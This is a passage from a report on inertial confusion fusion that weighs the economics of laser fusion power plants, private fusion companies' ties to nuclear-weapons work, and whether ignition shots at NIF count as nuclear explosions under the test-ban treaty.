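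Makers of cheap targets would also have to avoid the flaws that spoiled many of NIF's shots, or design targets that work despite them. A power plant can tolerate some duds, since only its average output matters, but each dud still wastes a target and 25 MJ of electricity. The frozen targets also have to survive being shot into a hot chamber, and the beams have to hit them in flight, whereas NIF's operators hold the target still and spend hours aligning it.

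Firing less often would let the plant spend more on each target. At one shot a second, the same plant would need 2,500 MJ per shot and would earn ten times as much from each, so it could afford a target costing two or three dollars. But the chamber would have to withstand the equivalent of 600 kg of TNT every second, instead of 60 kg ten times a second.

### Tritium and the chamber

Deuterium comes from seawater, but tritium hardly occurs in nature because it decays with a half-life of about 12 years. Makhijani puts its price at $30,000 a gram or more. The example plant would burn about 0.45 milligrams of tritium per shot, which would cost $13, roughly ten times the revenue from the shot.

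The plant would instead have to breed tritium by surrounding the chamber with lithium. When a neutron strikes a lithium-6 nucleus, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium. But each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and produces only one neutron, and some neutrons escape or hit something else. Designers therefore add a material such as lead or beryllium, in which one fast neutron can knock loose a second.

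Most of the tritium in a target would not burn. If 30 per cent burned, the plant would have to recover some 900 grams of unburned tritium from the chamber every day, on top of the tritium it bred. Makhijani points out that some of the unburned tritium would lodge in metal surfaces. Losing even a few per cent would be expensive, and the lost tritium would be radioactive.

The chamber has to let neutrons through to the lithium and still last for years. Neutrons carry about four fifths of the fusion energy, and over time they displace atoms in steel and make it brittle. X-rays and debris carry the rest and strike the inner wall directly. Makhijani assumes a plant would use lead hohlraums because gold would cost too much. If each contained one gram, operators would need to clear away and recycle more than 800 kg of lead dust and fragments a day, and keep it off the optics. Livermore had to lower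 NIF's laser energy in 2026 because of debris damage from a few hundred shots a year.

The National Research Council's committee expected an inertial fusion plant to be expensive to build, so the plant would have to run nearly all the time to pay for itself. Repairs would make that harder, because work inside a radioactive chamber is slow and needs remote-controlled machinery.

### Two readings of the 2022 result

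Optimists treat the shot of December 2022 as the turning point. Scientific American's *Fusion Energy Needs Continued U.S. Leadership to Secure Our Energy Future* argues that it established the "fundamental scientific feasibility" of fusion as an energy source. Even before ignition, in 2013, a panel on targets that worked alongside the National Research Council's committee judged the physics of a power-plant target to be "a modest step" from the physics at NIF.

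Makhijani accepts that ignition was a great scientific achievement but thinks NIF's approach is unlikely to produce economical power. He calculates that the energy released per unit of electricity used must rise at least 500-fold, and the firing rate must rise from one shot a day to perhaps ten a second. Together, he writes, these amount to an improvement of hundreds of millions of times.

That product overstates the difficulty, because it multiplies problems that have separate solutions. Smaller lasers already fire many times a second, and building a large one that does the same would require no new physics. The energy shortfall has also narrowed since he wrote. Measured from the record shot of 2025, it is a factor of about 400. A laser with 10 per cent efficiency would supply a factor of 15 to 20, and the remaining factor of 24 would have to come from higher target gain.

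His objections about cost are harder to answer. NIF's results since 2022 have shown that higher gains are possible, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a factory can make a target for 30 cents, how long a chamber lasts or how much tritium a plant can recover. Livermore designed NIF to fire one shot at a time, so it cannot test any of these at a realistic rate.

The optimists also claim slightly too much about the physics. The National Research Council's committee suggested five milestones for each type of machine: ignition, reproducible modest gain, gain high enough for a reactor, the same gain with an affordable target, and the same gain at the required firing rate. NIF has passed the first and arguably the second, although its yields still vary widely between shots of the same design. Nobody has reached the third. A gain of 100 is still a prediction from simulations, and the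 simulations were badly wrong about NIF's first campaign.

Makhijani's argument is mainly about hohlraums, and he concedes that ignition may help other kinds of fusion machine. Direct drive would remove the hohlraum and its debris, but no direct-drive target has ignited. In 2013 the committee thought the choice between lasers, particle beams and pulsed power was still open, and the companies now raising money have not agreed on one either.

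### How officials have presented NIF

The Department of Energy announced the result on 13 December 2022 in a press release that promised advances in national defence and clean power, in that order. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm said the result brought the country a step closer to abundant carbon-free energy. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, thought a power plant was probably still a few decades away. She also spoke of keeping the nuclear arsenal "safe, secure, and effective". Makhijani reports that scientists on that day's technical panel named weapons modernisation as one of the goals, and he gives them credit for making clear that the weapons work came first.

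When these statements were made, fusion energy was a distant possibility, but the weapons work they described was about to begin. Less than three years later, Livermore was using ignition shots to irradiate plutonium from warheads.

Makhijani recalls that talk of energy and astronomy increased as NIF's ignition slipped further behind schedule. When Livermore missed its deadline in 2012, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Livermore Fails to See the Light* (2012) criticised NIF's defenders for offering stockpile stewardship as a second justification in case the energy one failed. Stewardship was the reason Congress paid for NIF, so the complaint had the project's history backwards, but it fairly described what the public had been hearing. Livermore had a programme for designing power plants, Laser Inertial Fusion Energy, before NIF achieved ignition.

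Outside specialist circles, NIF's energy research still gets more attention than its weapons work. When Budil and Tammy Ma, who directs Livermore's fusion energy institute, spoke in New York in June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations advertised the event by asking whether the energy of the stars could "power your home". It mentioned American competitiveness and energy security, but not nuclear weapons.

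The National Research Council's committee wrote that NNSA "does not have an energy mission". It expected energy research to diverge from weapons research after ignition, because only energy researchers would need fast lasers, durable chambers and cheap targets. The committee recommended that the Department of Energy set up a national inertial fusion energy programme under a single office once someone achieved ignition, but private investors moved faster than the government.

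### Companies building on NIF

Inertia Enterprises, in Livermore, follows NIF's method most closely. Its founders include Andrea Kritcher, who led the design of the December 2022 shot. The company raised $450 million in February 2026 and opened its headquarters that July. *Fusion energy company opens research HQ in Livermore* (Strzemp, 2026) gives "mid-2030" as the date for a working plant. This presumably means the mid-2030s, because the company does not expect to finish its prototype laser until 2029.

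Inertia designed the laser, called Thunderwall, with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Each unit would deliver 10 kJ of ultraviolet light per pulse, about as much as one of NIF's 192 beams, but would fire ten times a second with an efficiency of 10 per cent. Its pulse energy would be 50 times that of existing diode-powered lasers, according to *美新創固態雷射定案 每秒發射10次攻核融合商用* (2026), a report from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. Inertia also plans a pilot factory for targets. The company's first power plant would have nearly 1,000 lasers and supply 50 megawatts to the grid, and later plants would supply more than a gigawatt.

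These figures imply a different design from the example above. A thousand such lasers would deliver 10 MJ per shot, nearly five times what NIF uses. At ten shots a second, they would draw 1,000 megawatts of electricity. With 40 per cent conversion, the plant would need a gain of 25 to run the lasers and about 26 to have 50 megawatts left over, although a pilot plant could fire more slowly. A gain of 50 would supply a gigawatt to the grid, with the other half of the output running the lasers. Inertia would build a much bigger laser so that it could use targets with lower gain. This seems a sensible trade, because gain usually rises with laser energy and the target physics is less certain than the laser. Even so, a gain of 26 is six times NIF's record.

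Xcimer Energy, in Colorado, wants to use gas lasers instead of glass ones. The Department of Energy approved its early plant design in June 2026 and then agreed to pay it up to $30.5 million for reaching further technical goals, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion firm Xcimer announces fresh DOE milestones award* (2026). For comparison, NNSA spent $433 million on inertial fusion at Livermore alone in 2025. Blue Laser Fusion, a smaller Californian company, raised $34 million in the autumn of 2026. Semiconductor Today's *Blue Laser Fusion raises $34m in private placement* describes its pulsed lasers as intended for both fusion power and defence, as beam weapons.

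Pacific Fusion builds on Sandia's Z machine instead of NIF's laser. In August 2026 it broke ground on a $1 billion campus in Albuquerque, where it plans to link 156 pulsed-power modules into a single machine. In November New Mexico approved a radioactive materials licence that allows the company to operate the machine, according to World Nuclear News' *Pacific Fusion secures key licence for New Mexico campus* (2026). The company's goal for 2030 is "net facility gain", which World Nuclear News' *Pacific Fusion breaks ground on New Mexico facility* (2026) defines as more fusion energy than the machine had stored at the start of the shot.

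Facility gain is a much tougher test than the target gain Livermore uses, because it includes nearly all the losses in the machine. NIF's record shot would have a facility gain of about 0.03 at best. Even a machine with a facility gain of one would return only 40 per cent of the energy it consumed as electricity. A plant would need a facility gain of ten to feed back no more than a quarter of the electricity it generated.

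It would also have to fire about once a second, and each shot of a pulsed-power machine destroys the metal that carries the current to the target. In 2013 the National Research Council's committee noted that hardly anyone was working on replaceable conductors or on chambers strong enough for such large yields. Pacific Fusion's first machine is not meant to solve this, and the journalist James Dinneen points out in *Fusion energy's pivot to nuclear weapons* (2026) that it will not generate electricity.

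### Weapons work for private machines

The example power plant needs 250 MJ per shot. Weapons scientists would like a similar yield, more than 200 MJ, to fill gaps in their understanding of nuclear explosions, but a weapons laboratory would be content with one shot a day and could pay far more for it. A company that reached high yields but couldn't produce them cheaply enough for a power plant could therefore still sell to NNSA.

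NNSA signed a memorandum of understanding with Pacific Fusion on 25 August 2026, the day it announced the groundbreaking in Albuquerque (NNSA, 2026). The memorandum covers collaboration on high-yield fusion and high-energy-density science but commits no money, and any specific project will need a separate agreement. Brandon Williams, NNSA's administrator, said that working with companies could expand capabilities that support the nuclear deterrent while advancing American "energy dominance". Keith LeChien, Pacific Fusion's co-founder and chief technical officer, offered the company's technology wherever it could help protect the United States and its allies.

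Descriptions of Pacific Fusion's machine differ as much as descriptions of NIF. Many news reports on the groundbreaking focused on clean energy. Two weeks later, Heather Somerville of the *Wall Street Journal* described a plant for subjecting weapons parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast, in an article that nuclear-news partly reprinted as *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026). Dinneen noticed that her article did not mention electricity. He reports that Pacific Fusion could lease or even sell the machine to the government.

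NNSA has good reasons to be interested in Pacific Fusion. The agency's own plans put a high-yield facility in the 2040s, and it is unclear whether the government will pay for a major upgrade of Z. Pacific Fusion is building a short drive from Sandia with private money, so NNSA will lose little if the company fails. One Sandia researcher told Dinneen that high yields could help "future-proof" changes to warhead designs.

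Other companies combine fusion energy with defense work. Fuse (2026) presents nuclear effects testing, which exposes equipment to radiation like that from a nuclear explosion, as part of its business. A subsidiary already provides radiation services to US government agencies, and Fuse has announced a five-year research agreement with the Nevada National Security Sites, where the United States used to test its nuclear weapons. Xcimer is working on pulsed laser weapons as well as power, according to Dinneen.

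Some veterans of the weapons laboratories want to go further. Exchange Monitor's *Publication Notice* (2026) introduced a July column by Paul Hommert, a former director of Sandia, and Bob Webster, a former deputy director of Los Alamos. Dinneen quotes their claim that commercial fusion and stockpile stewardship depend on "the same technologies", so progress in one speeds up the other. At the Hudson Institute, Heinrichs, Creedon and Remler also call for a new partnership between government and industry. They think inertial fusion matters too much to national security to be treated as an ordinary energy technology, and that its commercial promise is too great for the laboratories to set the schedule.

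Hommert and Webster's argument holds for drivers and high-yield targets, but not for everything else a power station needs. Weapons scientists have little use for a target that costs 30 cents or a chamber that lasts for a billion shots. Money from NNSA could keep a fusion company in business until it solves those problems, or it could encourage the company to put them off. Fusion companies also compete with the national laboratories for staff. Dinneen reports that leading fusion researchers have left the laboratories for start-ups, which pay better and offer a chance to fight climate change. NIF's supporters in the 1990s had counted on the laser to attract such people to weapons work.

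Congress may turn these arrangements into a regular market. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that would authorise public-private partnerships for "nuclear effects testing capabilities" (Exchange Monitor, *SASC advances fiscal 2027 NDAA summary with SLCM-N language*). The committee's summary does not mention fusion, but Fuse and Pacific Fusion are obvious candidates. The bill would also let the government start up to two more nuclear weapons programmes, which would increase demand for testing. The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Exchange Monitor, *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*), and the two chambers must agree on one text before it can become law. Even then, the partnerships would need money from a separate spending bill.

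## Does the nuclear test ban allow fusion explosions in a laboratory?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans every nuclear explosion, however small, and NIF's best shot released as much energy as two kilograms of TNT in a fraction of a billionth of a second. The United States, which signed the treaty in 1996, maintains that such a shot is not a nuclear explosion under the treaty. Other governments have largely accepted this, but some arms-control lawyers and scientists have not. The treaty's wording gives them a reasonable case, though the behaviour of governments since 1975 weakens it. The bodies that could rule on the question will not exist until the treaty enters into force.

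### What the treaty bans

Article I of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (1996) commits each state "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Each state must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its control, and must not cause, encourage or take part in anyone else's. None of the treaty's 17 articles defines a nuclear explosion.

The negotiators based this wording on the 1963 treaty that banned testing in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Without the words "any other nuclear explosion", a state could have set off a bomb for a civilian purpose, such as excavation, and learned something useful about weapons. For much of the CTBT negotiations, China wanted to keep the right to peaceful nuclear explosions. It eventually settled for a clause that lets a future review conference take up the idea, but only by consensus.

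The purpose of an explosion therefore makes no legal difference. The legality of NIF's shots depends on whether an igniting capsule explodes in the treaty's sense of the word, not on whether the shots help energy research or the weapons programme pays for them.

The United States decided at the outset of the talks that a technical definition of a nuclear explosion was unnecessary and would probably cause problems, according to the Clinton administration's analysis of the treaty for the Senate, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*. Zerriffi (2000), in *Legality of laser fusion under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, recalls that when a numerical limit was discussed, four pounds of TNT (1.8 kg) became a rough dividing line, which matched the Department of Energy's internal definition of a nuclear detonation. President Clinton came out in favour of a "zero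 yield" treaty in August 1995. The State Department's letter in the US Senate's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1997) accordingly describes a ban on all nuclear explosions, "however small".

Because the treaty's limit is zero, whether an experiment is allowed depends on what counts as an explosion, whereas a limit of four pounds would have let governments argue about measurements. The Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* says that zero applies to both fission and fusion, but that the treaty is less clear about what a nuclear explosion is. The article interprets the treaty's intent as a ban on any sudden release of fission or fusion energy that could serve as a weapon or lead to one.

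Critics of NIF also cite the treaty's preamble, which describes an end to nuclear explosions as "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons". However, this is an expected effect of the ban and creates no separate duty. The negotiators rejected a proposal to outlaw preparations for a test. The Clinton administration told the Senate that designing, developing and producing nuclear weapons would remain legal, as long as nobody set off a nuclear explosion.

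### The legal basis for laser fusion

The American argument starts from the older Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them or any other "nuclear explosive device". At the first NPT review conference, in 1975, the Swiss delegation asked how the treaty applied to laser fusion, which several countries were beginning to study.

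*The Question of Pure Fusion Explosions Under the CTBT* (Jones and von Hippel, 1998) reproduces the American reply. It concerned nuclear reactions started in millimetre-sized pellets by lasers or energetic beams of particles. These reactions release energy extremely fast, but the energy is "non-destructively contained within a suitable vessel". The United States had concluded that such an energy source was not a nuclear explosive device under the NPT, but added that this conclusion relied on its understanding at the time of a technology still at an early stage.

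No state opposed the statement, according to the National Research Council's *Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013). Jones and von Hippel, then at Princeton University, write that the statement rested on an unspoken assumption that nobody could shrink a powerful laser or particle accelerator, with its energy supply, enough to fit inside a bomb or on a missile.

Germany wanted assurances about fusion under both treaties. When it joined the NPT in 1975, it put on record an earlier assurance that controlled fusion technology "will not be affected by the Treaty", which appears in IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020). When it signed the CTBT, it declared that nothing in the treaty should ever "prejudice or prevent research into and development of controlled thermonuclear fusion" or its economic use. The CTBT allows no reservations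 to its articles, so the declaration could not create an exception, but it is good evidence of how Germany understood the treaty. Although its wording is peaceful, the declaration also helps the United States, because the purpose of an explosion is irrelevant under Article I. If a German shot for energy research is not an explosion, neither is an identical American shot for weapons research.

The Clinton administration sent the CTBT to the Senate in September 1997. In the analysis that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, it argued that an activity can release nuclear energy without being a nuclear explosion, and that Article I bans only explosions. It then listed activities that the treaty does not affect:

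- computer modelling
- experiments with reactors that run in short, intense bursts
- experiments at pulsed-power facilities
- "inertial confinement fusion (ICF) and similar experiments"
- research on the properties of materials, including high explosives and plutonium
- hydrodynamic experiments, which use explosives to see how weapon materials flow when compressed
- the operation of nuclear power stations, research reactors and particle accelerators.

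On inertial confinement fusion, the analysis quotes the 1975 statement and concludes that energy releases at Nova and the planned NIF are not nuclear explosions. The National Research Council notes that the Obama administration kept this position.

The analysis also asserts that all the negotiating parties understood this, because President Clinton had announced in August 1995 that the United States would continue a range of stewardship work. The announcement shows that the other governments knew of the American plans, but not that they agreed with the legal conclusion. Still, they had 13 months to object before they signed the treaty.

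### The argument that ignition is an explosion

Zerriffi worked at the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), whose president, Arjun Makhijani, doubts that NIF leads to economical power. At the United Nations in April 2000, Zerriffi argued that the United States was applying an interpretation of the NPT to the CTBT. The NPT forbids some states to have a certain kind of object, "essentially something that looks like a bomb", while the CTBT forbids all states to cause a certain kind of event. An activity can therefore be legal under one treaty and illegal under the other.

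The critics' best point is that the 1975 statement covers only explosive devices, and something can explode without being one, as a boiler can. To apply the statement to the CTBT, the United States has to assume that only a nuclear explosive device can produce a nuclear explosion. The negotiators may have meant that, but Article I does not state it.

The treaty does not define a fusion explosion, so IEER proposed that one happens when the fuel ignites. Zerriffi took ignition to mean that the fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers, and he compared it to the point at which a fission chain reaction becomes self-sustaining. In 2000 NIF was still under construction and the proposal was hypothetical. By IEER's definition, NIF set off its first nuclear explosion on 5 December 2022 and had set off ten by October 2025.

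Zerriffi admitted that the definition might not be perfect, and it produces odd results. The shot of August 2021 would not count, although its fuel heated itself faster than it cooled. That self-heating is more like a fission chain reaction than a favourable energy balance is. A less efficient machine could also release far more energy than NIF without producing an "explosion", as long as it used even more energy than it released to drive the target.

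In November 1999, Senator Tom Harkin of Iowa asked the Energy Secretary why the treaty should ban fission explosions but not fusion ones. Five months later, Zerriffi knew of no formal reply. John Holum, a senior State Department official, had told the *New York Times* that he believed the treaty had dealt with the issue but that it was a fair question.

In 2002 IEER and the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, a disarmament group, published a joint report that accused five countries of violating the treaty. According to *US groups call for NIF closure* (Hatcher, 2002), the United States was building NIF and France was building Laser Mégajoule. Britain was helping to pay for NIF, and companies in Germany and Japan were supplying laser glass for both machines. The charges against Britain, Germany and Japan presumably rest on the duty not to encourage or take part in another state's explosion.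 Makhijani, who co-wrote the report, said there was some evidence that a few states had agreed to "brush this issue under the rug" without telling the others. NIF declined to comment.

Six months after NIF's first shot with a target gain above one, John Burroughs of the Lawyers Committee returned to the subject in *Nuclear Fusion “Breakthrough”?* (2023). He sees "no question" that ignition at NIF is a nuclear explosion, so that the CTBT on its face prohibits it. He adds an argument that does not depend on the meaning of "explosion". Article VI of the NPT obliges its members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, and he thinks the programme NIF belongs to is contrary to the spirit of that promise because it plans to maintain the American arsenal for many decades.

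### Replies to the objection

Burroughs sets out the main replies himself. NIF's explosions are tiny, take place inside a sealed chamber and need an enormous building, so they have little in common with a warhead test. The confidential negotiating record may show that other governments went along with the American interpretation. He thinks it more likely that the United States reached an understanding with its main allies, but does not know.

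He concludes that critics "are not in a strong position to argue" that NIF indisputably violates the norm against nuclear testing. He still considers its experiments "at least illegitimate" under the CTBT because they are part of a weapons programme. This judgement is more moral or political than legal, because Article I applies equally to civilian and military explosions.

Another problem with the critics' reading is that it would ban fusion power plants. The plant described in the previous section would ignite 864,000 targets a day. If each ignition is a nuclear explosion, the treaty bans the plant, even in a country with no nuclear weapons and no interest in them. Burroughs wants laser fusion separated from weapons work, but that would not solve the legal problem he describes. Germany was so careful to protect fusion research that it is unlikely to have knowingly signed a treaty with this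 effect.

A treaty's words are usually given their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and the negotiating record is then checked for support. The ordinary meaning of "explosion" favours the critics, because Livermore's capsules release energy very suddenly and blow themselves apart. The argument from purpose is less clear. According to its preamble, the treaty is meant to make better weapons harder to develop, and NIF makes weapons science easier, but no state could use a laser that size as a bomb. The negotiating record is closed, which leaves the conduct of governments. They have let laser fusion go ahead for half a century, and this is probably enough to make the American reading the better one.

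### Why fission has a limit and fusion does not

For fission, the United States treats criticality as the boundary of a nuclear explosion. This is the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. Each fission in plutonium releases about three neutrons, some of which escape and some of which split further nuclei. If each fission leads on average to *k* more, a single fission produces a total of

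1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

as long as *k* is less than one. With *k* at 0.9, the total is ten fissions, and the reaction dies out. If *k* goes above one, the sum has no limit, and the reaction grows until something stops it. American weapons scientists therefore use too little plutonium in their explosive experiments for *k* to reach one. In two such tests in Nevada in 1997, instruments that could have detected the equivalent of less than a milligram of TNT found no fission energy at all, according to the Arms Control Association. NIF's record shot released two million times as much as that.

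The rule has exceptions even for fission. The burst reactors on the Clinton administration's list briefly exceed criticality, until their fuel heats up and shuts the reaction down. Jones and von Hippel doubt that this would trouble anyone who worries about the treaty.

Fusion has no boundary as convenient as criticality is for fission. Hot deuterium and tritium fuse at some rate long before the reaction can sustain itself, and laboratories all over the world produce small numbers of fusion neutrons, so a strict limit of zero would end nearly all fusion research. Ignition is the closest equivalent to criticality, but the United States could not adopt it as the limit without giving up NIF's main goal.

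It has not adopted any other limit either. Zerriffi worried that if explosions equivalent to tens of pounds of TNT were acceptable, then 100, 500 or 1,000 pounds might be too. The conditions in the 1975 statement do little to prevent larger explosions. A target with ten times as much fuel as NIF's would be only about twice as wide. The example power plant's targets could therefore still be described as "millimetre-sized", though each would release as much energy as 60 kg of TNT.

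Requiring the vessel to survive sets little limit either, because engineers can build larger vessels. In the 1970s Los Alamos proposed a power station that would set off a 50-kiloton bomb every day in an underground cavity and run on the steam. Like laser fusion, the station would have contained its explosions, so the 1975 statement excludes it only by specifying pellets and beams.

### A proposed limit for other kinds of fusion

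Jones and von Hippel did not seek to restrict laser fusion. They were concerned about the phrase "and similar experiments" on the administration's list. Weapons laboratories were also trying to cause fusion with magnetic fields or high explosives, and explosives, unlike lasers, can fit into a weapon. Officials had debated what "similar" should cover but had published no guidance. The physicists proposed two interim limits on fusion not driven by lasers or particle beams, to apply until governments had openly reviewed whether this research could lead to a bomb with no fission stage.

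The first was a maximum of about 10¹⁴ neutrons per experiment. The idea came from the American physicist Richard Garwin, who had suggested it to Chinese weapons experts in February 1996 for fusion driven by high explosives. He proposed a limit equivalent to a tenth of a gram of explosive, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴ fusion reactions. Russian laboratories had reported between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ neutrons from such experiments in 1992, so the limit would have capped them at roughly the level already reached. Los Alamos and the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov had produced 10¹³ neutrons from a magnetised plasma, and the limit would also have postponed their joint experiment to crush a similar plasma inside a metal liner.

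Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapons expert, had suggested the second limit, a ban on tritium. Deuterium alone gives enough neutrons for scientists to see what is happening in an experiment, but it is unlikely to ignite. The ban would have been easy to accept at first, because tritium is radioactive and hard to handle, so researchers usually put off using it as long as they can.

The table compares several yields with the proposed limit, counting one neutron for each deuterium-tritium reaction. The limit was never meant for lasers, so the NIF figures are included for scale and do not imply a breach.

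| | Fusion energy (MJ) | Neutrons | TNT equivalent | Multiple of the proposed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and von Hippel's limit | 0.00028 | 10¹⁴ | 0.07 g | 1 |
| Z machine's 2020 record, converted to deuterium-tritium | 0.002 | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.5 g | 7 |
| NIF, December 2022 | 3.15 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 0.75 kg | 11,000 |
| Four pounds of TNT | 7.6 | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 kg | 27,000 |
| NIF, April 2025 | 8.6 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 kg | 30,000 |
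| NIF after the planned upgrade | 30 | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 7 kg | 110,000 |
| Possible successor to NIF | 200 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 48 kg | 700,000 |

NIF's record shot was the first to exceed the four pounds of TNT that Zerriffi remembered from the negotiations. Even the 200 MJ that weapons scientists want from a successor is only about 1/21,000 of the energy of a one-kiloton explosion. These yields are still far below a weapon's, but no rule sets how large a laboratory fusion explosion may be.

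The Z machine's record shot complied with both limits, because it used pure deuterium and produced about 10¹³ neutrons. The same implosion with tritium would have broken both. A future pulsed-power machine that stored 20 MJ, as Z does, and released more fusion energy than it stored, which is Pacific Fusion's goal, would produce more than 70,000 times as many neutrons as the limit allows.

Pulsed-power fusion machines have a weaker legal position than NIF, though probably still an adequate one. The Clinton administration's list names experiments at pulsed-power facilities, but the 1975 statement covers only lasers and particle beams. In 2013 the National Research Council still described the status of pulsed-power fusion under the NPT as unclear. That matters most for a country without nuclear weapons that wants to build one. Jones and von Hippel thought governments should settle the question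 openly at an international conference, as the United States had done for lasers in 1975, rather than leave it to the weapons laboratories.

### The 2017 ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in July 2017, forbids its members to develop, test or possess nuclear weapons. Like the CTBT, it does not define testing. Evans (2020), in *Remedying the limitations of the CTBT?*, examines whether it covers methods that the CTBT permits, such as computer simulation and subcritical experiments. He concludes that the ban on developing weapons covers these methods better than the ban on testing does.

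Under a ban on development, the legality of a NIF experiment would depend on what it contributes to, rather than on the physical event in the chamber, as it does under the CTBT. Burroughs thinks the ban would cover NIF experiments that contribute directly to changing existing weapons or creating new ones. The October 2025 shot, which exposed plutonium from a new W87-1 core to neutrons, would be an obvious candidate whether or not it was an explosion, while a shot to study white dwarf stars would not be covered.

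IALANA, an international association of lawyers against nuclear arms, and other disarmament groups proposed that the 2017 treaty extend in some way to inertial confinement fusion. The negotiators could have done this by banning research or defining testing broadly, but they did neither. The treaty also does not clearly stop a member from keeping or acquiring knowledge about weapons. It binds only the states that join it, and no state with nuclear weapons has joined. Burroughs hopes that it will still influence international law more generally.

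### The test ban's present status

The CTBT will enter into force 180 days after 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors in the mid-1990s, have ratified it. Thirty-five have ratified. The other nine are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, the date of a change to its entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026).

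Since late 2025, both the United States and Russia have threatened to resume testing. President Trump has accused Russia and China of testing already, which they deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

Until the treaty enters into force, the United States has only a signatory's weaker duty, which the National Research Council describes as not acting against the treaty's fundamental restrictions. International custom may also forbid nuclear tests. Evans finds general agreement that it forbids them in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

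The delay also means that nobody with authority has had to decide whether the treaty allows laser fusion. Once in force, the treaty would have a conference of its members and a 51-member executive council. Burroughs suggests that these bodies could investigate the dispute or seek an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. Members could also amend the treaty to set a limit for fusion, but any member, including the United States, could block an amendment by voting against it.

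## Do such facilities help or harm arms control?

Critics say that NIF and similar machines let the United States keep improving its nuclear weapons under a test ban meant to prevent that. Defenders reply that the machines helped the country give up testing. Both sides have evidence. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and its officials have confirmed every year since 1996 that it does not need to. But the stewardship program began when no new weapons were being designed and now supports new warheads, and China is building a larger laser than NIF. Since October 2025 the Trump administration has threatened to resume testing, mainly because it accuses China and Russia of testing in secret, and better lasers cannot settle that dispute.

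### The charge that stewardship evades the test ban

In April 1995, as governments were deciding whether to extend the NPT indefinitely, Veiluva, Burroughs and colleagues (1995) made the case against the new machines in *Laboratory Testing in a Test Ban/Non-Proliferation Regime*, written for two campaign groups, the Western States Legal Foundation and Greenpeace. They argued that the states that signed the NPT in 1968 wanted a test ban because it would stop the development of new weapons. A ban on explosions alone no longer does this, they reasoned, if laboratories can supply much of what designers used to learn from tests. They also thought that spending billions of dollars to get around the expected ban was hard to reconcile with Article VI of the NPT, which calls for good-faith negotiations on disarmament, and that a government that has invested so much in weapons science has less reason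 to give the weapons up.

They could point to official documents. In its 1994 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon told the Department of Energy to keep the ability to "design, fabricate and certify new warheads" without underground tests. In its budget request, the department called laboratory experiments the best available way to exercise designers' judgement once testing had stopped.

Prager and Córdova Carrizales made much the same argument in April 2026, after three decades of stewardship. They call the programme a "test-ban work-around". Its research and technology budget has grown from $2 billion in 2019 to a requested $4.2 billion in 2026, and official plans require it to be able to maintain the stockpile for at least 50 years. In their view, this commits the United States to nuclear weapons for most of the century and encourages other countries to catch up.

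They also doubt that the work adds anything to deterrence, since no enemy would count on thousands of American warheads failing. Veiluva and colleagues had earlier argued that a country that wants only to retaliate needs a reasonable chance that its warheads will explode, while exact performance matters more to one that threatens to strike first and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces.

This is convincing for random failures. If one warhead in ten were a dud, an enemy facing 1,000 of them would still have to expect 900 explosions. A flaw shared by every warhead of one type would be more serious, because part of the arsenal could fail at once. But the United States has several types, and an enemy would have to know about the flaw and risk its survival on being right.

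Prager and Córdova Carrizales are less convincing when they write that the United States learns more about nuclear explosions from stewardship than it did from real ones. They quote a former head of Livermore's explosives centre, who said that scientists had moved from watching explosives blow up to studying their chemistry, crystal structure and ageing. Those studies improve knowledge of a weapon's materials but don't show that a new weapon will work. Sharp and Wood-Schultz, the Los Alamos veterans who regard testing as the only proven check, complain that stewardship never tests the complete weapon. If they are even partly right, stewardship is a poor substitute for testing when a design is really new.

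The test ban probably still constrains weapons designers, though less than its early supporters had hoped. Laboratory science seems good enough for old warheads and modest changes to them, but not for radically new designs. Disarmament groups have accepted something like this. The Arms Control Association's *NGO Statement for the 14th meeting of the CTBTO Article XIV Conference* describes new warheads as "more difficult, although not impossible" to develop without explosive tests.

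### How other governments saw the programme

In a 1994 review of stewardship for JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, Drell and colleagues warned that other nations might see it as an attempt to develop "ever more sophisticated nuclear weapons". They thought technically less advanced countries were especially likely to believe this, because they would not appreciate how much the lack of testing limits weapon designers.

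Mello (1995), in *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, a review for a Livermore campaign group, accused JASON of contradicting itself. The panel described stewardship as compensation for the loss of testing, but also wanted to avoid any appearance that it would leave the United States better at designing advanced weapons. These aims are compatible in principle, since a programme could make up for lost tests without going further, but foreign governments cannot tell whether it goes further when most of the details are secret. JASON proposed declassifying much of the work, and a senior declassification official objected that this would help other countries to build weapons.

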